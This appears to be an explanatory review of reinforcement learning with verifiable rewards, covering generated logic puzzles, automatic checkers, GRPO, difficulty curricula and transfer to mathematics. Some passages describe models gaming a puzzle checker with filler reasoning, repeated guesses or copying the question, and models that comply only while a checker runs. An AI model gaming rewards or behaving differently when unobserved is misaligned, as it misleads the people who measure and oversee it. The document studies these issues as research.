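# Does training on generated puzzles and rules carry over to open-ended reasoning, honesty and norms?

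## Generated tasks, automatic checkers and what counts as transfer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that passed. The method suits school mathematics, computer code, formal proofs and logic puzzles, and for many of these another program can generate an unlimited supply of problems. Most of what people ask of a language model is different, because no program can reliably mark a piece of advice, a summary of a long contract or a decision to admit ignorance. How much of what a model learns from checkable problems carries over to such work is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for ability and conduct.

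### A puzzle, its generator and its checker

Knights and Knaves is a family of logic puzzles that the logician Raymond Smullyan named in 1978. They take place on an island with two kinds of people: knights, who make only true statements, and knaves, who make only false ones. In one puzzle, a visitor meets two inhabitants, A and B, and A says, "We are both knaves." If A were a knight, the statement would be true and A would be a knave, which is a contradiction. So A is a knave and the statement is false, which means that at least one of the two is a knight, and that must be B.

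A program can solve a knights-and-knaves puzzle by trying every combination of identities. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) treats each identity as a variable that is true for a knight and false for a knave, and each statement as a constraint: a knight's statement must be true and a knave's false. Suppose there are two people, A and B, and A says they are both knaves. There are four possible combinations. A can't be a knight, because the statement would then be false, and this rules out two of them. They can't both be knaves, because the statement would then be true. The only remaining possibility is that A is a knave and B is a knight.

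New puzzles are also easy to generate. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that takes a random seed, the number of people, and a limit on how wide and how deep each statement may branch. The program draws a random statement for each person. The simplest statements say that somebody is lying or telling the truth, and the others combine simpler statements with "not", "and", "or", "if … then" or "if and only if". The program redraws any statement that nobody on the island could make, such as a person plainly calling themselves a liar. A solver then tries every combination of knights and knaves, and the program keeps the puzzle only if exactly one works. With eight people there are about 10^24 possible puzzles, and roughly 30% pass that test, so plenty remain. A last module turns the abstract puzzle into English,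 with random names and 18 ways of reporting a remark.

A *generated task* is a problem that a program makes this way, from rules and random parameters. The method works for many kinds of problem besides the island puzzles. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 generators, covering areas such as algebra, geometry, graph problems and games, each with a program that marks the answers.

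That marking program is the *checker* (many papers say "verifier"). The checker that Xie, Huang and colleagues use accepts a response only if its conclusion identifies every person correctly, so seven right out of eight scores nothing. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains on the same puzzles with a checker that adds two scores. The format score is +1 if the reasoning and the final answer are each inside their own pair of tags, in the right order, and −1 otherwise. The answer score is +2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a readable answer with a mistake in it, and −2 if there is no readable answer. On the puzzle above, a well-formatted "A is a knave, B is a knight" therefore gets 3, and a well-formatted "both are knaves" gets −0.5.

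Early versions of this checker missed several shortcuts. Models answered without reasoning, guessed several times, repeated the question instead of reasoning, or filled the reasoning section with a phrase like "thinking process here". The team tightened the format rules until they considered the reward nearly unhackable. The +2 still depends only on whether the identities are correct, so a lucky guess preceded by plausible text earns full marks. A blind guess is right one time in four with two people and one time in 256 with eight.

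A checker can verify a solution without having a stored answer. For Sudoku, *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) tests a finished grid against the rules of the game, and several grids may pass. Because checking is often far easier than solving, designers can in principle train models on problems they could not easily solve themselves.

### Where the reward comes from

A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) usually follows. Developers collect good solutions, and the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example solutions. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely.

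For open-ended requests, where no checker exists, the score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on people's comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and which scores whole responses. Training a language model on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because a reward model only approximates human judgement, training can push the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates.

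*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that gave RLVR its name, kept the RLHF objective and replaced the reward model with a verification function, which pays 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for any other. Training maximises

v(x, y) − β · KL

where v is the payment for answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the model at the start of training, and β sets the price of drifting. Without that second term a model could sacrifice everything else it does well for the sake of the reward.

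The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that checking answers with a program avoids the cost and subjectivity of human comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one way RLVR can fail, which is that solutions pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests. That "only" understates the problem, since the tricks that turned up in *Logic-RL* all fit this description or come close to it, even though the puzzles had a single unambiguous answer.

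### One training step in numbers

Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the model answers the puzzle about A and B eight times and gets two answers right. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the group's mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each right answer a score of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one a score of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) gets the score of the answer it is in, and the update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

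The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 in this case, which turns the scores into +1.73 and −0.58. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out this division. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is because the standard deviation is small on very easy and very hard problems, and dividing by a small number can make training unstable.

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean is 0, every answer scores 0, and the reward doesn't change the model. The same happens if all eight are right, because the mean is then 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the size of the update depends on how much the marks within a group vary. The update is largest when the marks are evenly split and zero when they are all the same. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all the marks in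 a group of eight are the same with probability p^8 + (1 − p)^8. That is about 10% of groups at p = 0.25 and 66% at p = 0.05, where most of the computing time spent on the problem doesn't improve the model. This is why a generator with adjustable difficulty is so useful.

Blind guessing on a two-person puzzle also gets two out of eight right on average. The reward for a single answer does not reflect how the model reached it, so a right answer receives the same +0.75 whether it came from sound deduction or luck, and any bad reasoning that led up to it is rewarded too. Training can still favour deduction, because over thousands of larger puzzles it produces far more right answers than luck does.

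### What counts as transfer

*Transfer* is a change in a model's behavior, caused by training, on tasks that were absent from that training. It can be hard to establish that a task is new to the model, because a well-known benchmark may be absent from the puzzle training but present in the pretraining data. Showing that the training caused the change requires a comparison, at least with the same model before training and preferably with a copy that received an equal amount of other training.

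Researchers use "transfer" for very different distances between training and test tasks. For a model trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people, these distances are roughly as follows.

| Distance | Example | What marks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | A five-person puzzle with new names and statements | The same checker |
| Harder instances | An eight-person puzzle | The same checker |
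| Another puzzle | A Sudoku | A different checker |
| Another subject | A competition problem in algebra | Comparison with the known result |
| Open-ended work | Advice on whether to sign a contract | People, or a model that stands in for them |

The tasks from the second row down are *out of distribution*, meaning they differ from the training tasks in kind, length, difficulty or setting. Marking becomes uncertain in the last row, so a measured gain there may reflect the judges' taste.

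Even the first row needs care, because a model may have memorised puzzles instead of learning to solve them. Xie, Huang and colleagues test for this by changing one statement in a training puzzle so that the solution changes too. A model that has only memorised the old answer will get the new puzzle wrong. To test for broader transfer, Stojanovski and colleagues start with a held-out task in the same domain, then move to tasks in other domains and established mathematics benchmarks. Developers can also overfit to a test through their own choices, even if the model never trains on it. To guard against this, *Tulu 3* divides its benchmarks into a development set, which the team consulted while building the models, and an unseen set used only on the finished models.

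How many attempts a test allows makes a large difference to what it measures. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, and *pass@k* the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate pass@k by drawing n answers to each problem, counting the c correct ones and averaging

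1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the chance that k answers, picked at random from the n, include at least one right one. For the eight answers above, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best of the k answers. A user has no such oracle and gets one answer, so pass@1 is closer to what the user experiences. Large values of k are useful for finding out what training did to the model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats pass@k as a measure of which problems a model could potentially solve. On that view, if training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, it has mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already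 produce, which researchers call elicitation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the boundary of the model's reasoning has moved if it can solve problems that the original model could not solve in the same number of attempts.

This reading is safe only where blind guessing is unlikely to succeed. Ten blind guesses at a two-person Knights and Knaves puzzle include the right answer 94% of the time, and 256 blind guesses at an eight-person puzzle do so 63% of the time, so a high pass@k on puzzles with few possible answers is weak evidence of any ability.

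### Ability and conduct

Ability is what a model can do when a task calls for it, while conduct is what it does when it has several options. Conduct includes whether the model follows an instruction it could ignore, admits that it does not know something, or keeps to a norm when breaking it would be advantageous. A model can become excellent at Knights and Knaves puzzles, which involve working out who is lying, and remain as likely as before to mislead a user. Stronger reasoning could even make its misleading answers more convincing. Higher scores in mathematics are therefore no evidence of greater honesty, and a model that follows instructions more reliably may be no better at algebra.

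Conduct does not move as a block either. Obedience and honesty usually go together, until a user asks for help in deceiving someone.

We might expect generated tasks to affect conduct because programs can check some requirements on behaviour. *Tulu 3* added *constraints* from an existing list, each with its own verification function, to ordinary instructions, producing nearly 15,000 training prompts. Typical constraints are "include the word kiwi" or "answer in valid JSON", a format for structured data. A program can check compliance instantly and without dispute, and new combinations are easy to generate. People have to judge a norm such as "do not mislead the user" case by case, they disagree about the hard cases, and their time is expensive. A developer may therefore prefer to train on checkable constraints and hope that the model also learns the norm.

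The rule leaves out much of the norm, including its purpose. The checker will pass a useless response as long as it contains the word "kiwi". The rule also doesn't specify when it should be set aside, whereas any sensible assistant would drop a formatting requirement if the user were describing a medical emergency. Designers can add exceptions, but each one needs its own test, and new exceptions arise faster than anyone can program them. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes the failure of rule-based rewards to scale to complex tasks as a key limitation of existing RLVR methods. That limitation matters here because following norms is among the most complex tasks.

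A model may comply with a rule because it has learned to do what the instruction asks or because it has learned to do whatever satisfies checkers. As long as the checker is accurate and always running, both kinds of model earn the same reward on every prompt, so further training on those prompts won't separate them. They behave differently only when nothing checks the response, or when the model has reason to believe that nothing does. Showing that training on rules has improved a model's conduct therefore requires tests in those conditions, and such tests are much harder to build than an automatic checker.

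## How the difficulty and variety of tasks shape learning

A generator can produce unlimited puzzles, but a model can still stop learning from them. If the puzzles are too easy or too hard, the training updates shrink to nothing. If they are too similar, the model masters a few patterns and has nothing left to learn. Developers can therefore adjust the difficulty of each kind of task and the number of kinds, and several teams have tried to measure how much each adjustment helps.

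### What an environment contains

Papers call the setup for one kind of task an *environment*, which Zeng and colleagues define as an input template, a problem generator and a checker. In their sorting environment, the template is a request to sort a list of numbers in ascending order, with a gap for the list. The generator fills the gap with random numbers, and the checker compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. The generator also takes a difficulty level, which is a whole number starting at 0 with no upper limit. For sorting, a higher level means a longer list, and a list at level 20 is nearly seven times as long as one at level 0.

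The checker has an advantage over the model because it can run programs, while the model has to work everything out in text. Often, as with Sudoku, the checker doesn't need to solve the problem. The Sudoku generator doesn't either, because it starts from a completed grid, shuffles it in ways that keep it valid, such as relabelling the digits, and blanks out some cells.

Integration works in a similar way. The generator builds a random function, say x·sin x, and differentiates it mechanically. The model receives only the derivative, sin x + x·cos x, and has to find a function with that derivative. The checker differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the derivative it was given, so x·sin x + 7 also passes. If the generator instead picked a random function to integrate, the answer might not be expressible in elementary functions.

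Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand for a collection called RLVE-Gym. They drew on programming contests, mathematical operations, optimisation, textbook algorithms and logic puzzles, including Knights and Knaves. They also included problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once.

### Keeping problems at the right difficulty

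The training method, RLVE, keeps a separate difficulty range for each environment, from a lower level ℓ to an upper level h. Both start at 0. For each new problem, the program picks an environment at random and then a level at random between ℓ and h. It counts only the model's answers at level h. When the count reaches 128 (16 answers to each of 8 problems), the program raises h by one if at least 90% of those answers are right. It then resets the count to zero, whether or not h went up.

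The lower level, ℓ, rises only when the range would otherwise cover more than four levels. When the top level, h, goes from 3 to 4, the range 0 to 4 would cover five levels, so ℓ rises to 1. From then on, the model trains on four neighbouring levels, three it has passed and one it is still working on. If ℓ stayed at 0, the share of hard problems would shrink as h rose. By the time h reached 19, only one problem in twenty would come from the top level, instead of one in four.

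Updates are largest when half the answers are right, but a 90% threshold still leaves room for learning. If the model has a 90% chance of getting each answer right, it gets all sixteen answers to a problem right only about 19% of the time, so most problems at that level still change the model.

To test whether adjusting difficulty matters, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model, separately on sorting and on multiplication. They compared adaptive difficulty with three fixed ranges (0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100). With the narrowest range, the share of problems that produced any update eventually fell to zero, because the model had mastered every problem in that range. The wider ranges kept producing some useful problems, but far fewer than adaptive difficulty did. Models trained with adaptive difficulty also did better on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that the team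 had kept out of training.

The team then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the upper difficulty levels ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others, which shows how hard it would be to choose good fixed levels in advance. Training on a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results than adaptive training for all four models. This is a fairly weak comparison, however, because more than a third of the fixed-range problems were above the highest level that any adaptive environment had reached, so much of the computing time was spent on problems the models probably couldn't solve. A fixed range chosen separately for each environment would have been a harder test, although finding those ranges would take trial runs.

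RLVE can raise the difficulty but never lower it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, use a controller that moves in both directions:

new level = old level + β · (accuracy − target)

β sets how fast the difficulty level changes, and the level stays between 0 and the environment's maximum. If the model forgets something, its accuracy falls below the target and the problems get easier again. The system also retires an environment when its difficulty has stopped rising, replaces it with another from the pool, and may bring it back later. Xu and colleagues found that performance dropped when they removed either the controller or the replacement rule.

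### More problems or more kinds of problem

A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether adding more environments still helps. They trained four models with the same setup on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each including the smaller collections. The single environment was multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of sixteen added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. For all four models, accuracy on the 50 held-out environments rose as the collection grew.

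This is good evidence that a single narrow task isn't enough, but it doesn't show how far the benefit reaches. The held-out environments come from the same suite as the training ones, and some closely resemble them. One held-out task is finding a minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network), and the set of 256 includes several variants of it. Another is CountdownClose, and the 256 include CountdownEqual. A larger collection is more likely to contain a task similar to any given test task, which may explain some of the improvement. There was also only one sequence of collections, so the result for "one environment" comes from multiplication alone.

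Tests from outside the suite are therefore more informative. The team started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with RLVR for more than 20,000 GPU hours, until it stopped improving on its dataset of about 136,000 problems. They then trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours, and its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead took 3,600 GPU hours and raised the average by only 0.49 points.

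A model that has exhausted one dataset might benefit from almost any new one, so this comparison doesn't show that generated environments are special. A second experiment partly addresses this objection by starting from a different 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. It compared RLVE with DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, under identical conditions. RLVE scored about 2 points higher on average, with comparable results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Building DeepMath-103K had cost roughly $138,000 and taken roughly 127,000 GPU hours.

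Both results come from very small models. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models, adding a smaller mathematics dataset and 2,739 environments of their own, converted automatically from programming problems. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, three of them mathematical.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7 | 35.9 |
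| DeepMath-103K | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| MATH (7,500 problems) | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| RLVE | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| SCALER | 40.2 | 54.3 |

RLVE did worse than both mathematics datasets on the smaller model and better on the larger one. Training on any of the four sources of data added at least 12 points, while the choice among them made a difference of only 2 or 3. So for a model that has had no reinforcement learning, getting some suitable training matters far more than which kind. The advantage of generated environments is mostly that they are cheap and don't run out.

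### Environments written by a language model

Writing 400 environments by hand takes a lot of expert work. Zeng and colleagues tried using language models instead, but found the quality hard to maintain because the models wrote ambiguous questions and fragile checkers. He, Weir and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *RESYN* by filtering what the model wrote. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topics, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and asked for eight environments on each. A language model then reviewed the code and the questions, and sent failures back for one revision. The team also had the model attempt the problems and dropped any environment where its success rate didn't fall as the difficulty level rose. They kept 418 of the roughly 800 environments.

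Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems from these environments raised its score on BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%. On BBEH, a harder version of the same benchmark, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%. The paper reports these as relative improvements of 14% and 27%. The second figure sounds larger than it is, because always giving the most common answer to each BBEH task involves no reasoning and scores 13.1%, only about one point below the trained model.

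The BBH gain is more substantial, but it should also be discounted somewhat. With three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model scored 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%, so the examples alone closed much of the original gap. The team also drew some of its topics from BBH by showing a language model one problem from each task and asking for keywords. These one- or two-word keywords are unlikely to leak answers, but they steer the training towards the skills BBH tests. A rise from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is harder to explain this way.

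He and colleagues then held the number of problems at about 16,000 and varied how many environments they came from. The model scored 75.2% on BBH with 400 environments, 69.9% with 100, and 71.2% with 25. The largest collection clearly gave the best result, but 25 environments did slightly better than 100, so the choice of environments must matter too. Three runs are also too few to establish how the score changes with the number of environments.

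Another of their experiments tests the idea that checking is easier than solving. When the language model wrote out its own solutions and the reward came from matching them, the BBH score was 68.8%. When it wrote code to compute the answers, the score was 74.9%, nearly the same as with full checkers. Most of the benefit on BBH seems to come from using code, and comparatively little from checking answers without solving the problem. On BBEH, the three methods scored within half a point of each other.

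### Whether the gains level off

Results from 2026 differ on how long adding environments keeps helping. Xu and colleagues report gradual improvement from 8 environments to 2,739. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, found almost no improvement beyond 50. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, averaged 49.2 over six benchmarks before training, 50.2 after training on 50 environments, and 50.4 after training on 300.

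Xu and colleagues started with models fresh from pretraining, which still have a lot of room for easy gains, while Xiang and colleagues started with one that had already had extensive further training. Xiang and colleagues' training run was also short. It used only 6,400 problems, or about 21 per environment when there were 300 environments, which may be too few to learn much from each. Their study is good evidence of a plateau for small training budgets, but it doesn't show what a longer run would do.

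Xiang and colleagues got past their plateau by joining environments together. If one environment outputs a list and another takes a list as input, a program can chain them into a new task and still compute the right answer. In some of these tasks, the model must give the result of every step in the chain. In others, it is given the starting point and the final result and must work out the order of the steps. Fifty environments combined this way gave an average of 50.8, better than 300 separate ones, and 300 combined gave 51.9. The model earned higher rewards during training on the separate environments, but that training carried over less. Longer chains helped only up to a point. In a test with one type of chain, five steps gave the best average and six did worse, although the differences were half a point or less.

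The structure of a task can matter even when a model trains on only one kind. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single type of logic problem, in which the model has to work out which of several statements follows from a list of facts. The simplest version has only "if … then" rules. Harder versions add "and", "not", "or" and finally "for all". The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the length of the proof, with an exponent of 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the length of the proof therefore roughly doubles the training in the first case and multiplies it by about six in the second. But training on the richest logic also transferred better. It raised the average score over eight benchmarks by up to 10.66 points, and the gains were still growing, while those from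 simpler logic levelled off early.

Counting environments is a crude way to measure variety. Ten environments that all involve following "if … then" rules may add less than one that requires a new kind of step. *EnvFactory* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, reports a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, and suggests that the later additions overlapped with earlier ones. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even without overlap.

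### What large laboratories use

Large developers include puzzle collections like these in broader training mixtures. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 21 environments, which include the puzzles of Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski and colleagues) as well as mathematics, code, safety, long documents and tool use. The developers removed prompts that the model always got right and ordered the rest from easy to hard. They found that training on all the environments together gave steady gains, whereas training on only one caused severe losses on other benchmarks. Variety therefore also protects abilities that the model already has. Because the puzzles were part of a mixture, we can't tell from the final scores how much they contributed.

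More recent reports emphasize realistic work. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA added an environment in which the model searches company filings to answer an analyst's questions, and trained on checkable rewards and human preferences at the same time. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes collecting failures reported by its employees and rebuilding the situations as training environments. Both companies still use automatic checks, but they also spend considerable effort making the tasks resemble what users do, which suggests that abstract puzzles are not enough.

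### Varied in what sense?

The 400 environments in RLVE-Gym require very different algorithms but are otherwise nearly identical. The prompt states the whole problem, the goal is fixed, and the answer is something like a number, a list, a grid or a formula. Even environments with names like CowDanceShow and EmperorWorries pose precise algorithmic problems. By contrast, someone who asks whether to sign a contract may leave out the most important fact, or may not have decided what they want from it. A good adviser has to notice this and ask, but a model gets no practice at doing so from sorting lists.

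Larger collections don't fix this, because their designers choose tasks that a program can check. He and colleagues removed topics that didn't suit rule-based checking. Xu and colleagues kept only programming problems with exactly one correct output, which could be a number, a list or a string of text. *TRON* (2026) extends the same design to 520 environments with images, which widens the range of inputs but keeps fixed goals and automatic marking.

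*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) acknowledges the concern that worlds made purely of code may lack richness of meaning. It proposes keeping the rules in code and having a language model supply the content. A scheduling problem could then appear as a hospital rota or a school timetable. The model being trained would practice finding the problem inside a realistic description, though the problem would still need a checkable answer.

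Zeng and colleagues leave tasks without checkers, such as creative writing and in-depth research, to future work, and note that the difficulty of these tasks is also hard to control. A generator can make a puzzle harder by adding a number to a list, but nobody knows how to make a letter of condolence harder to write by a set amount. All 400 environments have a checker, so adding more like them only gives a model more practice at satisfying checkers.

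## From puzzles, games and formal proofs to mathematics and science

Researchers who look for transfer from generated puzzles usually test mathematics first. A competition problem has a definite answer, so a program can mark it reliably, and it looks very different from a puzzle about knights and knaves. Many models get better at mathematics after training on puzzles. It is harder to find out why, because reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write longer answers, finish them, and put the result where the marking program can find it. Any of these raises a mathematics score even if no skill has carried over from the puzzles.

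### Training on puzzles alone

In *Logic-RL*, from early 2025, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people. Its accuracy on test puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were not in the training, it rose from 1% to 67%. Although the training contained no mathematics problems, the model's score also rose by 38% on the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and by 125% on the harder AIME.

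Both of those figures are relative to the starting score. A rise from 4% to 9% is a gain of 125%, as is one from 40% to 90%. The paper plots the absolute scores but doesn't give the numbers. A model of this size probably started near zero on the AIME, where a few extra correct answers make a large relative gain.

The experiment also has no control group. During the first 1,000 steps, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 2,000, and a model that writes four times as much has more room to check its work, whatever it trained on. Xie and colleagues argue that length is a side effect. They compared a training run in which accuracy rose while responses got shorter with one in which responses got longer without any gain in accuracy. But the runs also differed in their settings and the difficulty of their puzzles, so the comparison shows only that longer responses aren't enough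 to raise accuracy. It doesn't show how much they contributed to the mathematics scores. A comparison with a copy of the model trained for equally long on mathematics, or on a task that requires no deduction, would have been more informative.

The model was already checking its work and exploring alternatives by step 10, after about 80 puzzles, and the words associated with these habits then gradually became more frequent. Eighty puzzles seem too few to teach a model how to check an argument. More likely, it had picked up the habit in pretraining, and the reward made it check more often.

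Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the puzzle results. Xie and colleagues measured it as

accuracy on training puzzles × (1 − share of those still solved after a small change)

A model that solves 90% of its training puzzles, but fails a third of those after someone's statement changes, has a memorisation score of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. When the team fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, this score rose quickly but accuracy on new puzzles barely improved. Reinforcement learning improved that accuracy much more and hardly raised the memorisation score. The comparison covers only puzzles, so we can't infer from it what produced the gains in mathematics.

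Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, widened the training to seven kinds of puzzle: Knights and Knaves, Sudoku, nonograms (pictures rebuilt from clues about each row and column), cryptarithms (sums with letters in place of digits), magic squares, zebra puzzles (matching people to houses, nationalities and so on) and questions about whether a network is connected. The reward covered the format, valid intermediate steps and the final answer. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.5% to 48.2%.

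The benchmarks differ greatly in size, however, and the average gives each the same weight.

| Benchmark | Questions | Before (%) | After all seven puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.33 | 20.00 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 47.50 | 55.00 |
| Gaokao 2024 | 91 | 32.97 | 47.25 |
| Minerva-MATH | 272 | 26.47 | 24.26 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 32.59 | 31.85 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 92.34 | 91.58 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 66.34 | 67.26 |

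The 3.7-point average gain comes entirely from the three smallest tests, where the trained model correctly answered two more AIME questions, three more AMC questions and thirteen more questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. On the four larger benchmarks, the score fell by an average of 0.7 points. If every question counts equally, the overall gain is only about 0.6 points. The Gaokao gain is unlikely to be pure luck, but the results are much weaker evidence of a general improvement in mathematics than one would expect from the 3.7-point average.

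Wong and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model on each puzzle. Training on nonograms gave the highest average, 46.8%, Knights and Knaves gave 45.8%, and zebra puzzles lowered the average slightly to 44.0%. One AIME question moves the average by almost half a point, so most of these differences are too small to rank the puzzles. The combined training did better than training on any single puzzle, which fits the earlier evidence that variety helps.

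The gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty, rated 5 to 7.5 on the paper's scale. On easy problems (1 to 3.5) and very hard ones (8 to 9), accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. Wong and colleagues think this is because medium problems require elimination and chains of deduction, which the puzzles train, while easy problems need only routine calculation and very hard ones need specialised tricks. They may be right, but the pattern doesn't show that deduction carried over, because almost any general improvement would produce a similar one. For example, if training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 on every problem, accuracy would rise from 50% to 60% on a medium problem, but only from 95% to 96.6% on an easy one and from 2% to 3% on a very hard one.

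### How the source of training matters

A more informative design trains copies of one model on different subjects and tests each copy on the others. Stojanovski and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the task categories of Reasoning Gym. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash means they report no test for that pair.

| Test category | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithmic tasks | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
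|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Thirteen of the sixteen scores went up, some of them a lot, but both ARC scores went down. In each ARC puzzle, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out what change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Training on algebra and training on games each lowered the model's already low ARC score by about a third. Training on logic also lowered the games score slightly. Transfer can therefore be negative, even between tasks that all look like puzzles.

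Some of the large gains are suspicious for a different reason. Before training, the model solved under 1% of the geometry tasks but 48.5% of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that includes geometry. It probably failed the generated tasks partly for some reason other than geometry, such as answering in the wrong form. The evaluation gives no marks for format, but the program that checks answers may still fail to recognise a correct answer in the wrong form. Training on any other Reasoning Gym category would help the model answer in the right form.

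The sizes of the gains fit this suspicion. If the gains came mainly from shared mathematical skill, we would expect training on algebra to help with algebra at least as much as training on algorithms does. But training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score by 29 points, while in a separate experiment, training on some algebra tasks raised accuracy on a held-out algebra task by only 12 points. The two experiments used different test problems, so we can't compare these gains directly.

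To test transfer to human-written mathematics, the team trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. These problems are closer to human-written mathematics than puzzles are.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2 | 76.7 | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

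Only the Qwen model's 9.7-point gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance would produce. The Llama model's 1.1-point gain is little more than one standard error of the difference, and the 0.5-point gains on GSM8K are well under one. The two models had similar scores at the start, and the Llama model trained for longer (800 steps against 600), so neither starting score nor training length explains the gap. The prompts may explain some of it. The GSM8K test gave the model eight worked examples and the MATH test gave none, so a model that had only learned how to set out its answers would gain more on MATH. Qwen models have also improved at mathematics when the reward was random, which makes their results hard to interpret. The gain nearly vanished when the same recipe was applied to another model of the same size, so it reflects the model as much as the training data.

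In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each of four subjects and tested each copy on all four. Each copy trained on 5,000 problems, with the same algorithm and settings. "Logic" in their study means Knights and Knaves, and "puzzles" means a mixture from Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle families. The tests were MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and held-out problems from the two puzzle sources. Each cell in the table shows accuracy in percent at the first and last training steps.

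| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Knights and Knaves | Enigmata puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Knights and Knaves | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
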